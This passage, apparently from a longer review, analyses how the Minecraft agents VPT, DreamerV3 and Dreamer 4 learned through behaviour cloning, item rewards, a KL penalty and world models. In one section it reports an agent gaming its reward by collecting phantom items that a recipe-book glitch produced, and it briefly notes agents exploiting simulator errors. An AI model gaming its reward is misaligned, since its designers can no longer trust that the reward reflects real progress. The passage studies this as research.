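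The cause is probably visual. The test environment doesn't look exactly like internet video, and Baker and colleagues suspect that the larger models were fitted too closely to the look of the videos. Consistent with this, the largest model was the worst of the three at predicting the contractors' actions before the extra training, but the best after only a little of it. The comparison of sizes isn't perfectly clean, since the largest VPT model went through the data 30 times and the others 15. Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) met a similar problem in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, where compressing and resizing the training images in ways a person would hardly notice led to strong training results but poor live play.

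Free play also didn't show everything useful that the foundation model learned about Minecraft. Its crafting rates in free play stopped rising a third of the way through training. But when the researchers took copies from later and later in training and trained each one further on the house-building recordings, the later copies kept doing better.

More video also seems to have helped. Policies trained on up to 5,000 hours made no crafting tables in free play, and after further training on the house-building recordings, only the policy trained on the full 70,000 hours made stone tools. However, the stone tools could be due to a larger network, because the team used the 0.5-billion-parameter model only for the largest amount of data and the 71-million-parameter model for the rest, to save computing time.

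### No goal, many goals or a hidden one

The simplest reading is that the foundation model has no goal. It predicts the next keypress from the last few seconds and acts on the prediction. Nothing in its training required it to have a goal, and the lack of one accounts for both the jumble of activities and the lack of progress.

A second reading is that it has picked up many players' goals at once. *Learning to Act without Actions* (2023) describes data from the web as the product of a mixture of policies with different levels of skill or different goals. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *GROOT*, give the example of a player who stands in front of a tree with an axe. Some players will chop the tree and others will walk around it to explore, so to predict what comes next, one needs to know which of the two this player is after. In symbols, if g stands for a possible goal,

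P(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ) = Σ P(g | o₁, …, oₜ) P(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ, g)

where the sum runs over all the goals a player might have. The first factor is how likely each goal is, given the play so far, and the second is how likely a player with that goal is to take the action. An ideal imitator with a perfect memory would settle on one goal as the evidence built up and would then play much like a single person. One with a short memory might keep changing its mind, because a player collecting wood for a house and a player collecting it for tools can look identical for 6.4 seconds.

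But conflicting goals can't fully explain the lack of progress, unless the early-game videos were very poorly selected. Most people who start a new world want wood and a crafting table, so training on those videos should have removed much of the conflict. Yet even after a 2.5-fold increase, the model made only about one table every two hours.

The Crafter experiment gives cleaner evidence about what imitators learn from their demonstrators, because the demonstrators were themselves trained agents and Park and colleagues knew what they had been trained for. One kind received the game's standard reward, given for new achievements and for staying healthy. A "survival" agent also lost reward if it died, and a "gathering" agent received extra reward for collecting items. The researchers cloned a policy from each kind, and another from an equal mix of survival and gathering demonstrations, without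 using any reward in the cloning.

| Demonstrators | Clone's average episode, in steps | Tools made again after the first, per episode | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward | 324 | 0.2 | 77.7 |
| Survival | 7,191 | 7.6 | 97.8 |
| Gathering | 5,398 | 39.5 | 94.2 |
| Mixed | 6,320 | 20.0 | 97.7 |

The clones took on their demonstrators' priorities. Agents with the standard reward had no reason to stay alive once they had run out of achievements, so their episodes were short, and so were their clone's. The clone of the gathering agent kept making tools it already had. The mixed clone fell in between, but its average of 20 doesn't show whether each episode followed one demonstrator or blended the two. Knowing which would help a good deal in judging whether an imitator can hold on to one goal.

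Clones also picked up their demonstrators' lack of skill. When the survival agent had done only a twentieth of its training, its clone scored 64.8. Clones of good demonstrators could match them across all 22 of the game's achievements, including the diamond, so imitation alone can take an agent through a long crafting chain. But Crafter is much easier to play than Minecraft. The demonstrators typically reached a diamond in 712 steps without having to aim a mouse, while a person in Minecraft takes about 24,000 steps.

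The third and remaining reading is that the foundation model has the goal of advancing but lacks the skill. A lack of skill is certainly plausible, because a cloned policy that makes a small error can end up in a situation that no demonstrator encountered, where it has no example to follow. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026) shows this in a simulated table game in which players push a ball around with pegs. The clone learned to follow the ball, but its peg kept drifting to the edge of the board and staying there, and 60 times as much training data didn't bring its results up to the demonstrators'. Yue and colleagues dealt with the problem by having people take control whenever their agent got stuck and adding those rescues to the training data, but VPT's foundation model had no such training.

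The model-size results and the house-building recordings make a strong case that the model has hidden skill, but showing that it has a hidden goal would take separate evidence. If it had the goal of making a pickaxe but couldn't handle the crafting grid, it should keep returning to the grid, or collect more wood after wasting what it had, rather than wander off toward whatever came next. Baker and colleagues counted the items the model obtained but not its attempts, so their published figures don't show which of these it does. They released the trained model and the game environment, so anyone could count the attempts.

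Even that count wouldn't decide between the first two readings. Training rewards the policy only for getting the left-hand side of the formula right. A network could do that by estimating what the player wants, as on the right-hand side, or by linking pictures directly to keypresses. In ordinary worlds, where players' goals and habits go together, either method would lead to nearly the same play. Greater skill wouldn't help separate them. The best Crafter clone plays as well as its demonstrators, but we still can't tell from its ordinary episodes whether it is trying to survive or only copying the actions of players who survive.

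## How reward and a KL penalty produced the diamond pickaxe

In free play, neither the foundation model nor the early-game model made even a wooden pickaxe. After reinforcement learning, the early-game model made an iron pickaxe in more than four out of five episodes and a diamond pickaxe in about one in 40. Baker and colleagues got this result by rewarding the agent for each item in the crafting chain and penalizing it for playing too differently from people. They also trained agents from other starting points and one without the penalty, which helps separate the effect of reward from that of imitation.

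The team used the 248-million-parameter version of VPT to save computing power. In each episode, the agent had 10 minutes (12,000 steps) in a new world, starting with an empty inventory. It played about 1.4 million episodes over six days, using 80 graphics processors and more than 56,000 ordinary processors that mostly ran the game. Jucys and colleagues note that this comes to over 230,000 hours of game time, more than three times the length of the video that the foundation model learned from.

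### What earned reward

The researchers built the reward function by working backward from the diamond pickaxe to its three diamonds and two sticks, then to the iron pickaxe, and so on down to logs. For each item, they estimated how many a person would gather on the way to a diamond pickaxe, and the agent earned reward for gathering up to that many.

The reward also covered some items that the chain doesn't strictly require. Coal serves as fuel and goes into torches, which light up caves and keep monsters from appearing. Five logs are enough for everything on the list, but the agent earned reward for up to eight, since a player who runs short can turn spare wood into fuel, sticks or another crafting table.

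Items fall into four tiers, with a base reward of 1 for wood and stone, 2 for items that involve coal, 4 for iron and 8 for diamond. Each unit of an item earns the base reward divided by the number of units a player is expected to gather, so all 20 planks together earn the same as one crafting table. Without this division, the agent might have kept making planks instead of moving on to the table.

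| Item | Base reward | Units that count | Reward per unit | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 1 | 8 | 1/8 | 1 |
| Planks | 1 | 20 | 1/20 | 2 |
| Stick | 1 | 16 | 1/16 | 3 |
| Crafting table | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Cobblestone | 1 | 11 | 1/11 | 6 |
| Stone pickaxe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Furnace | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Coal | 2 | 5 | 2/5 | 10 |
| Torch | 2 | 16 | 1/8 | 12 |
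| Iron ore | 4 | 3 | 4/3 | 16 |
| Iron ingot | 4 | 3 | 4/3 | 20 |
| Iron pickaxe | 4 | 1 | 4 | 24 |
| Diamond | 8 | no limit | 8/3 | 32, after three |
| Diamond pickaxe | 8 | no limit | 8 | 40, after one |

An agent that collects everything on the list up to its first diamond pickaxe earns 8 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 3 × 4 + 2 × 8 = 40 points. It can earn 24 of those points without finding a diamond, and the pickaxe is worth only 8. The designers set no limit on diamonds or diamond pickaxes so that the agent would keep going after its first success. With so much reward for intermediate items, the agent could easily have learned to collect them for their own sake.

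The reward can also mislead the agent. Once it has a wooden pickaxe, the fastest way to earn more reward is to dig straight down for cobblestone. But this leaves the crafting table on the surface, and the agent will need a table to make a stone pickaxe. It would do better to take a few seconds to break the table and carry it along, because the 11 pieces of cobblestone are worth 1 point altogether, while the stone pickaxe, the furnace and everything in the iron tier are worth 14. An agent that has never made a stone pickaxe has never received any of those 14 points, though, so its experience favors digging. Leaving the table behind then makes it harder for the agent to reach those rewards and learn to keep the table.

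### A penalty for drifting from human play

The usual way to help an agent find its first rewards is an entropy bonus, a small incentive to act randomly. If no action seems better than another, the agent tries them all. This works when there are few possible actions or when rewards are only a few steps away, but random keypresses in Minecraft hardly ever collect even one log.

Baker and colleagues replaced the entropy bonus with a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If no action seems better than another, the agent now does what a person might do. OpenAI explained the choice by saying that imitating people was probably a far more useful way to explore than acting randomly. The penalty is

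L = ρ × Σₐ π₀(a) log( π₀(a) / π(a) )

where π₀ is a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning, π is the policy in training, ρ sets the weight of the penalty, and the sum runs over all the actions a. The sum is zero when the two policies agree.

Suppose the agent is standing at a furnace, and the frozen copy would open it 5 percent of the time and keep attacking the rest of the time. If training makes the agent open the furnace only a hundredth as often, the sum rises to about 0.18. At a thousandth as often, it is about 0.30, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The penalty therefore increases as the agent gives up something that people occasionally do. It also penalizes improvements. If the agent learned to open the furnace half of the time, which would be sensible when it has ore to smelt, the sum would be about 0.49.

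This is why the researchers couldn't use one fixed weight. A high weight kept the agent from pursuing the reward properly, while a low weight didn't protect its earlier skills. They started with ρ at 0.2 and multiplied it by 0.9995 after every iteration of training, which halves it roughly every 1,390 iterations. After the full run of about 4,000 iterations, it was down to

0.2 × 0.9995⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.027

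By then the agent could depart from human play much more cheaply wherever reward favored doing so.

The KL penalty was meant to protect the foundation model's existing skills, especially smelting. The model never completed the process of smelting iron in free play, but its training videos included players using furnaces. It might therefore have had a latent ability to smelt, meaning a small chance of doing the right thing at a furnace with ore and fuel. Reinforcement learning starts with an agent that is still learning to chop wood reliably. All of its skills share the same network parameters, so the updates that improve its chopping can damage its smelting, and it has not yet earned any reward for ingots that would repair the damage. If the agent has lost the smelting skill by the time it first finds iron ore, it will never make an ingot by chance and so never get the reward that would teach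 it to make more. This kind of loss is called catastrophic forgetting. The penalty was meant to slow it until the agent made its first ingots, after which the reward of 4/3 points per ingot would maintain the skill.

### Four training runs

| Starting policy | KL penalty | Reward | Furthest progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random network | no, entropy bonus instead | almost none | occasional sticks |
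| Foundation model | yes | about 13 | iron ore and furnaces |
| Early-game model | yes | about 25 | diamond pickaxe |
| Early-game model | no | 4 at most | crafting tables |

Without imitation to start from, reinforcement learning failed even with a reward for every item. The agent that started from a random network never learned to collect logs reliably. It sometimes got sticks by breaking leaves, which is inefficient but requires neither logs nor planks.

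The agent that started from the foundation model did much better. It learned to make wooden and stone tools, which the foundation model had never made in free play, and went on to mine iron ore and make furnaces. But it didn't learn to smelt ingots. Baker and colleagues think the foundation model's chance of smelting was too low even when it had the materials, which would leave the agent with no successes to learn from.

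Dharna and colleagues, whose team includes one of VPT's creators, give a different explanation. The game has a recipe book from which players can choose what to craft. If a player clicks on an item there and closes the inventory before the ingredients reach the crafting grid, the item appears in the inventory although the player hasn't made it. It takes no ingredients and can't be used, but the reward function counted it. According to this account, the agent collected its reward for a crafting table this way and couldn't make a wooden pickaxe because it had no real table.

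That can't fully explain the published run, because an agent needs a working stone pickaxe to mine iron ore, and it can't make one without a real table. Dharna and colleagues may be describing an earlier run or an early phase of this one. The same trick could still explain why the published run stopped where it did, since an agent that got its reward for a furnace without making one would have nowhere to smelt its ore. Baker and colleagues don't discuss this possibility.

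The early-game model avoided the trap. The VPT team hypothesizes that its stronger tendency toward basic gathering and crafting protected it. Dharna and colleagues suggest that once an agent reaches the later rewards often enough, it also has good reason to abandon the shortcut. A phantom item brings an immediate reward, but an agent that can use a real table will usually lose more than it gains by settling for a phantom one.

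The model trained on house-building recordings started out as a better crafter than the early-game model and was already making stone tools. In a preliminary comparison with flat rewards and a stronger KL penalty, it also improved faster at first. The early-game model overtook it after about 800,000 episodes and showed signs of smelting iron, so the team chose the early-game model for the main run. The house builders had been told to use only wooden or stone tools, so their recordings may have done little to preserve what the model had learned about furnaces. If so, the early-game model's latent smelting skill, though useless at the start of training, mattered more than the house-building model's better early crafting.

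Without the penalty, the agent learned to obtain only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, the same items that the early-game model could already get without any reward. It stopped improving after about 100,000 episodes. At the same point in the main run, the penalty still had a weight of about 0.17.

Baker and colleagues attribute the stall to forgetting, but this agent differed from the main one in other ways. At the usual learning rate, which controls the size of each update, it didn't even learn to collect logs. The team tried five rates and kept the best, about a seventh of the usual one. The penalty had also replaced the entropy bonus, so removing the penalty left nothing to encourage exploration. An agent that stopped experimenting once it could make a crafting table would stall at the same point, even if it still had its latent skill with pickaxes.

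The team trained each agent only once because of the cost. Baker and colleagues argue that deep learning results tend not to vary much between runs. The gap between 4 and 25 points is probably too large to be due to chance. Chance could more easily explain the gap between 13 and 25, which depends largely on whether an agent happened to discover smelting.

### Whether forgetting explains the stall

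Baker and colleagues inferred that skills had disappeared because certain items never appeared. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues tested for forgetting directly in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024). In one of their tasks, a simulated robot arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull out a peg and push another object around a wall, in that order. They started with a policy that could do only the last two stages, trained it on the whole sequence and kept testing it on those two stages.

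The policy forgot the later stages while it was learning the earlier ones. After 100,000 steps, its success rate at pushing the object around the wall had fallen to zero. It eventually relearned the stage, but slowly and with a different solution, so its earlier skill had helped almost not at all. When the researchers made the policy rehearse examples of its old behavior throughout training, it completed all four stages 80 percent of the time. This is strong evidence that the process Baker and colleagues describe can happen, although a robot arm doing four short tasks is very different from an agent playing Minecraft.

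The same experiments raise a question about how VPT's penalty could have protected smelting. A penalty of this type normally compares the two policies only in situations the agent reaches. While the agent is chopping wood, the comparison can't directly measure what it would do at a furnace. Wołczyk and colleagues found that such a penalty failed completely on the robot task.

The KL penalty did much better in NetHack, a dungeon game where the starting policy, like VPT's, was an imperfect clone of a stronger player. It worked best of the methods tested and helped raise the best score by a neural network from about 5,000 to over 10,000. But it was poor at preserving the policy's skill at a block-pushing puzzle deep in the dungeon, where the agent rarely went early in training. Rehearsing recorded examples of the puzzle preserved that skill better. VPT's penalty may therefore have protected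 smelting only indirectly, by limiting how far the shared parameters could move and by keeping the agent's play varied enough to bring it to a furnace fairly soon.

Other researchers have had mixed results with KL penalties. In *ExT* (2025), a study of automated excavators, the penalty reduced forgetting of an earlier arm-moving task but made almost no difference to performance in new conditions. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a robot navigation policy did better without the penalty, probably because it was freer to adapt to obstacle layouts that were rare in its original training data. But the researchers protected that policy against forgetting in other ways, by freezing much of the network and limiting the size of each update.

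*KPHarness* (2026) also trained a Minecraft policy without the penalty. It trained a vision-language model on about 765,000 recorded action sequences, then used reinforcement learning on 32 tasks, with a reward only for completing the task. The reinforcement learning lasted just 400 steps, at a learning rate 200 times lower than VPT's. Learning rates aren't strictly comparable between such different networks, but a short stage at a low rate gives a policy less opportunity to forget. VPT had to learn much more from reward, so it probably needed some restraint like the KL penalty.

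### Success rates beside human players

The finished agent did better than the hired contractors at making iron pickaxes, slightly better at finding diamonds and much worse at making diamond pickaxes. The columns on the right show how often an agent or person who had obtained one item went on to obtain the next.

| Item | Agent | Contractors | Agent, given the previous item | Contractors, given the previous item |
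|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | over 80% | 57% | – | – |
| Diamond | almost 20% | 15% | about 25% | about 26% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% | about 13% | 80% |

The agent's episodes lasted 10 minutes, while the contractors had 20 minutes to make a diamond pickaxe. Baker and colleagues also report what proportion of contractors had obtained each item within the first 10 minutes, and they don't specify which limit applies to the figures of 57, 15 and 12 percent. If the limit was 20 minutes, the agent made iron pickaxes more often than the contractors did in half the time, and its shorter episodes may account for some of its trouble with diamond pickaxes. If it was 10 minutes, the comparison is fair and that trouble needs another explanation.

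The contractors were not necessarily experts either. Baker and colleagues describe them as proficient, but the job advertisement did not require previous Minecraft experience. "Human-level" here means about as good as a paid player of ordinary ability.

The agent and the contractors did equally well at getting from the iron pickaxe to a diamond, which is impressive because this is the longest stretch in the chain without any reward. But four in five contractors who found a diamond went on to make the diamond pickaxe, compared with only about one in eight of the agent's episodes that found one.

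The agent probably wasn't simply short of diamonds. Its average reward was 25, more than the 24 points available without finding any, yet at least four in five episodes had no diamonds. Even if all of those episodes earned the full 24 points, the rest must have averaged roughly three diamonds. Three is enough for a pickaxe, although a few episodes may have had many diamonds while most of the others had only one.

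Mouse control is also an unlikely obstacle, because the agent makes a diamond pickaxe the same way as an iron one, which it made in most episodes. It may have run out of time, or found its diamonds far from its crafting table without enough wood to make another. It may also have kept mining because another diamond was worth 8/3 points and might have been right next to the last one. Or it may have learned to make iron pickaxes but not diamond ones, because it rarely had the chance to practice with diamonds.

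### Ordered habits or a policy built around the pickaxe

Reward might have only put human habits in the right order, strengthening them one at a time until each finished item became the cue for making the next. Or it might have organized the whole policy around the diamond pickaxe.

Baker and colleagues report that the agent rarely collects the extra logs, places its torches or burns coal in the furnace. Of these actions, only collecting the extra logs earned a reward. The agent was rewarded for having torches and coal, whether or not it used them.

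The three extra logs the agent skipped were worth 3/8 of a point in total. Chopping them takes about nine seconds, which would earn reward at almost exactly the agent's average rate over a 10-minute episode, before counting the time needed to reach the trees. The agent therefore had little reason to delay going underground, whether it was pursuing diamonds or points. A cautious planner might still have wanted some spare wood in case it lost its crafting table.

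The torches are more revealing because they are in the agent's training curriculum, and it apparently learned to make them but rarely used them. An agent pursuing only the pickaxe would either place torches to see better and keep monsters away, or save time by not making them. Unused torches bring the agent no closer to a diamond, but making them earns up to 2 points. Torches were supposedly a means to the pickaxe, but rewarding them seems to have made them a separate goal.

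The unused torches also count against the idea that reward merely arranged human habits in sequence. People make torches to place them, and the KL penalty encouraged the agent to act like a person. If it had only been replaying human behavior, it should have placed torches too. The agent seems to have kept the part of the habit that earned reward and lost the rest. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the early-game model had just trained on the first five minutes of videos, when many players haven't yet entered a cave.

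Several other behaviors fit better with a policy built around diamonds. The agent learned to dig in efficient patterns, explore caves, and return to crafting tables it had placed earlier. It also burned its old wooden pickaxe as fuel when it moved on to iron tools. None of these behaviors was rewarded directly, since the reward table specified only which items the agent should get. The reward for cobblestone had even encouraged the agent to abandon its crafting table, but the agent learned to overcome this misleading reward at least some of the time.

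But people also dig in patterns, explore caves and go back to their tables, so the agent may have learned these behaviors from the videos. Reinforcement learning would then have made them more common because they often came before a diamond, without the agent having to represent the diamond as a goal. Baker and colleagues also describe the behaviors only qualitatively, without reporting how often the agent went back for a table or whether it did so only when it needed one.

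The agent rarely makes a diamond pickaxe, which weakens the case that its policy is built around making one. If it had made everything else for the sake of the pickaxe, we would expect it to reach the diamonds with sticks and a way to get a crafting table, then craft the pickaxe as soon as it could. Instead, it falls furthest behind people at this final step. A shortage of time could explain this, but nothing else in the agent's behavior shows that it was preparing for that step in particular.

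On balance, the evidence suggests that the rewards trained the agent to pursue a series of valuable items, and that it learned useful behavior for getting from one to the next. The policy was more than a fixed script, because the agent had to find its way through a new world in every episode and dropped human habits that didn't help it. But all four runs used the full set of rewards, which covered nearly everything the agent needed to make the pickaxe. To find out whether it could treat an item purely as a means, researchers could retrain it without one of the milestone rewards. If it got no reward for a furnace but still got one for iron ingots, it would have to learn to make the furnace in order to get the iron.

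Training for the pickaxe also made the agent more specialized. Cai and colleagues tested it on a range of other Minecraft tasks and concluded that it had lost the ability to do most things that don't lead to diamonds. The early-game model, which had no reward training, was better at exploration. We might expect this, since the agent became freer to drop behavior that earned nothing as the KL penalty faded. However, a poor result on another task doesn't prove that the agent has lost the skill, because it takes no instructions and so can't be told to stop looking for diamonds.

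## Diamonds learned inside a world model

VPT had learned from so much human play that it is hard to tell which of its useful habits came from reward. DreamerV3 avoids this problem because it learned to get diamonds without any recordings of people playing. Its successor, Dreamer 4, learned only from recordings and never played the game until its developers tested it. Both Dreamer agents practiced mostly inside a world model, a network that predicts the results of the agent's actions.

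### How DreamerV3 learns

DreamerV3 has three networks that train concurrently while the agent plays. The world model predicts what will happen, the critic estimates how much reward is still to come, and the actor, which is the policy, chooses the actions.

At each step, the world model compresses the observation oₜ, which includes the screen image and the inventory, into a short code zₜ. It also keeps a running memory, hₜ, of what has happened so far. In simplified form, with aₜ for the agent's action, Hafner and colleagues write this as

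hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

zₜ ~ q(z | hₜ, oₜ)

ẑₜ ~ p(z | hₜ)

The last line is a guess at the new code from memory, without the new observation. Training brings the guess closer to the real code. It also makes the memory and the code hold enough information to reconstruct the observation and predict the reward and whether the episode will continue. For example, if the agent has nearly broken a log free and attacks again, the model should learn to predict another log in the inventory.

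Once its predictions are good enough, the world model can run without the game. It starts from a moment in the agent's stored experience. The actor picks an action, the model predicts the next code and reward, and this repeats for about 15 steps, or three-quarters of a second of game time. The actor learns only from these short imagined sequences of codes, while the critic also gets some training on real experience. The model can predict further ahead than 15 steps. Given five frames of Minecraft and the actions that followed, it predicted the next 45 frames.

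Most of the rewards in Minecraft are much more than 15 steps away, so DreamerV3 needs the critic to estimate what lies beyond the end of the sequence. The critic learns to predict a target that combines imagined rewards with its own later estimates. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives a simplified version:

Rₜ = rₜ + γ[(1 − λ)vₜ₊₁ + λRₜ₊₁]

Here rₜ is the predicted reward, vₜ₊₁ is the critic's estimate for the next state, and γ is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of a reward with each step of delay. DreamerV3 sets γ to 0.997 and λ to 0.95. λ determines how much the target relies on the rest of the imagined sequence instead of the critic's estimate for the next state. At the end of the sequence, the critic's estimate replaces the rewards that would have followed. If the model predicts that the agent will die, the terms after rₜ drop out, so the agent loses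 all the reward it could still have earned.

The actor then learns to favor actions that turned out better than the critic expected. Leaving out some rescaling, training adjusts the actor's policy π to maximize

Σₜ [(Rₜ − vₜ) log π(aₜ | sₜ) + ηH]

where sₜ is the memory and code together, H measures how random the policy is, and η is a small weight that keeps the agent trying different actions. Suppose the agent is facing a crafting table with the planks and sticks for a pickaxe. If the actor happens to craft one in an imagined sequence, the model predicts a reward. Rₜ then comes out higher than vₜ, and crafting becomes more likely the next time.

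During play, though, DreamerV3 samples each action from the actor "without lookahead", as Hafner and colleagues put it. The world model still supplies the memory and the code, but the agent doesn't use it to compare possible futures. If the agent gathers spare wood before going underground, it does so because practice made that action likely in that situation. Any planning by this method took place during training. If a recipe changed, the actor would keep following the old one until further training corrected it, as would an agent with a stored successor representation.

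The actor could in principle have learned some form of planning, but it is a three-layer network that runs once per action, so it can do little planning within a single step. The memory it reads from is much larger and could do some of the planning over many steps.

The method separates the agent's knowledge from its rewards. On 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues stopped different training signals from shaping the world model, and found that performance depended mainly on learning to reconstruct observations and much less on learning to predict rewards. The world model's knowledge could therefore serve many goals, but the actor is less flexible because its training turned one set of rewards into fixed tendencies to act.

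### What "sparse reward" and "from scratch" mean

In Minecraft, DreamerV3 earns a reward of +1 the first time it obtains each of 12 items in an episode. Four come before any tool: a log, planks, a stick and a crafting table. The others are the wooden, stone and iron pickaxes, cobblestone, a furnace, iron ore, an iron ingot and the diamond. The agent also gets a reward of -0.01 for each heart of health it loses and +0.01 for each one it regains. Hafner and colleagues didn't check whether these health rewards helped.

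The reward is sparse in that an episode of up to 36,000 steps contains at most 12 of these larger rewards, but they mark each stage on the way to a diamond. An agent that has just made a wooden pickaxe, for example, needs only a piece of cobblestone to earn another point, because the designers had already identified cobblestone as the next step. A diamond earns the same single point as a log, whereas in VPT's scheme one diamond was worth more than 20 logs.

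"From scratch" means that all three networks started out random, and that the agent had no human recordings and no curriculum, which is a schedule that moves from easy tasks to harder ones. The team also used the same settings as for more than 150 other tasks, from Atari games to simulated robots. But it made the game considerably easier to learn:

| Part of the setup | What DreamerV3 had |
|---|---|
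| Senses | 64×64 image; exact counts of over 400 items; equipped item; health, hunger and breath |
| Record of progress | the highest count of each item so far in the episode |
| Actions | 25, one at a time, including single commands for crafting |
| Block breaking | a few steps per block |

Faster block breaking matters most for an agent that starts out pressing buttons at random. Hafner and colleagues estimate that breaking a block of wood at normal speed takes 400 consecutive attack steps. An agent choosing randomly among 25 actions would produce that sequence with a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁶⁰. Baker and colleagues' figure for a log was only 60 steps, which still gives a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁴. Hafner and colleagues reasonably argue that holding down a button isn't what makes Minecraft an interesting challenge.

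The easier controls also explain part of the difference from VPT. When Baker and colleagues started reinforcement learning from a random network, the agent earned almost nothing. DreamerV3's controls let an agent make a pickaxe with a single command, so human recordings are much less necessary. With these controls, PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm with no world model, earned an average of 5.1 points from a random start.

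### A diamond in every run but few episodes

Hafner and colleagues trained 10 separate agents for 100 million steps each, or about 1,400 hours of play. Training each agent took about nine days on one graphics processor. In the video on their project page, the first diamond came after 30 million steps, or 17 days of game time. All 10 agents found a diamond at some point, while none of the agents trained with the other algorithms did.

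By the end of training, though, DreamerV3 got diamonds in only 0.4 percent of episodes, or one in 250. This is consistent with every run finding a diamond, because a run would contain nearly 2,800 episodes even if each lasted the full 36,000 steps. The record across runs shows that the method reliably gets an agent to its first diamond, but not that a trained agent can reliably get one in a given episode.

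| Algorithm | Average score after 100 million steps |
|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 9.1 |
| IMPALA | 7.1 |
| Rainbow | 6.3 |
| PPO | 5.1 |

These scores are close to the average number of different items an agent obtains per episode. Diamonds barely affect them, contributing 0.004 points to DreamerV3's total, so the scores are better evidence of how the agents do earlier in the crafting chain. An episode can normally earn at most 7 points without a stone pickaxe and at most 11 without a diamond. To average 9.1, DreamerV3 must have made a stone pickaxe in more than half of its episodes.

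It did this in a new world each time. Videos on the project page show the agent searching for trees, swimming across lakes and crossing mountains. We would expect an agent that pursues goals flexibly in free play to reach the same item from different starts by different means. However, the videos show only successful episodes, and an agent could do much of this with habits such as "swim when in water" and "walk toward anything that looks like a tree".

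### Means that earned nothing themselves

DreamerV3's reward scheme is more revealing than VPT's because it left many necessary steps unrewarded. VPT earned a little for every log up to eight and for each of 11 pieces of cobblestone. DreamerV3 earned a point for its first log and nothing for the next, although one log isn't enough for a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe. It also earned nothing for placing the table, which it had to do before making a pickaxe, or for the second and third pieces of cobblestone it needed for a stone pickaxe. The agent regularly made the stone pickaxe, so it learned, without human demonstrations, to do things that were useful only because of what they led to.

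This could happen through the critic. A second log brings no reward, but once the agent has experienced what follows, the critic's estimate of future reward should be higher with two logs than with one. The actor then learns to collect the second log. The critic is the part of the agent that comes closest to valuing something as a means to an end. But DreamerV3 doesn't use the critic to choose actions during play, so the trained actor may have kept only the resulting habit of chopping until the inventory shows enough wood.

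The record of past items makes such habits easier to learn. Because the actor's input always includes the milestones it has passed, it could treat the crafting chain as a dozen separate stages, each with its own behavior. If the record showed a stone pickaxe but no iron ore, it would dig for iron. Such a policy would complete the chain in order without representing the diamond before the last stage. In ordinary play, it would look much the same as a policy that collected iron in order to get diamonds.

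The longest unrewarded stretch is the search for a diamond after the iron pickaxe. DreamerV3 rarely completes that stretch, but it bridges shorter gaps well, such as those between the first log and a wooden pickaxe, where a few unrewarded actions lead to the next reward. As with VPT, retraining without some of the milestone rewards would show how long a gap the agent can learn to bridge.

### Dreamer 4 practices on recordings

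Dreamer 4 learned from OpenAI's recordings of hired contractors, 2,541 hours of play including every mouse movement and keypress. Hafner and colleagues didn't let it practice in the game because they were interested in settings such as robotics, where letting a half-trained agent act can be slow or dangerous. The agent saw only the screen and used a mouse to craft through the game's menus, so it had none of DreamerV3's simplifications.

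Training had three phases. First, a 2-billion-parameter world model learned to predict the video from the recorded actions. The team then added a policy and a reward predictor to the same network. The policy learned by behavioral cloning from parts of the recordings where players completed one of 20 small tasks, such as mining a log, placing a crafting table or making a stick. The reward predictor learned to recognize when each task was complete. Both received the name of the current task as input.

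In the third phase, the policy practiced inside the world model. It started from a moment in the recordings and chose actions, the world model generated what would happen, and the reward predictor estimated whether the agent had done the task. Training made actions more likely if they turned out better than expected and less likely if worse. A penalty for moving away from the cloned policy, like VPT's KL penalty, kept the agent's behavior reasonable. This phase lets Dreamer 4 improve on the players it learned from, since cloning alone can only copy them.

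The approach depends on an accurate world model, so the researchers tested Dreamer 4's by having a person try 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The person completed 14, compared with only 5 in the best earlier Minecraft model. Dreamer 4's model still had a memory of just 9.6 seconds, and items in the inventory sometimes changed for no reason, which is a serious flaw for practicing a crafting chain. An agent can also learn to exploit its simulator's mistakes, but that doesn't seem to have been a major problem here, because practice in the model improved results in the real game.

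The researchers ran 1,000 test episodes of 60 minutes for each of several agents. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which each agent obtained an item.

| Agent | Crafting table | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT early-game model | 4.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cloning, no task names | 63.8 | 8.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Cloning with task names | 93.5 | 53.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Gemma 3, fine-tuned by cloning | 97.2 | 76.7 | 11.2 | 0 |
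| World model plus cloning, no task names | 90.6 | 38.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| World model plus cloning, with task names | 99.1 | 89.4 | 16.9 | 0 |
| Dreamer 4 | 98.5 | 90.1 | 29.0 | 0.7 |

Gemma 3, a general vision-language model from Google, had already learned from far more text and images than the other agents. Starting from it worked much better than cloning from scratch, but not as well as starting from the world model. Learning to predict Minecraft video apparently gives a policy more useful knowledge than learning about the world in general.

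VPT did poorly because the version in this comparison was trained without reinforcement learning. Hafner and colleagues excluded the version that found diamonds because it was trained by playing the game. They describe Dreamer 4 as using 100 times less data than VPT, but that figure includes all 270,000 hours of video that OpenAI found online. Dreamer 4 used about 28 times less data than the roughly 70,000 hours that remained after filtering.

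The new test also helps explain VPT's odd crafting habits. The foundation model made a crafting table in only 1.7 percent of hour-long episodes, whereas Baker and colleagues reported an average of 0.19 tables per episode. If both figures are right and the test conditions were similar, the model made about 11 tables each time it made any, which fits the idea that it was turning a whole stack of planks into tables with one click. The early-game model also picked up cobblestone in 6.9 percent of episodes without ever making a pickaxe, helped by accidents such as exploding creepers, so having an item doesn't always mean that an agent followed the crafting chain to get it.

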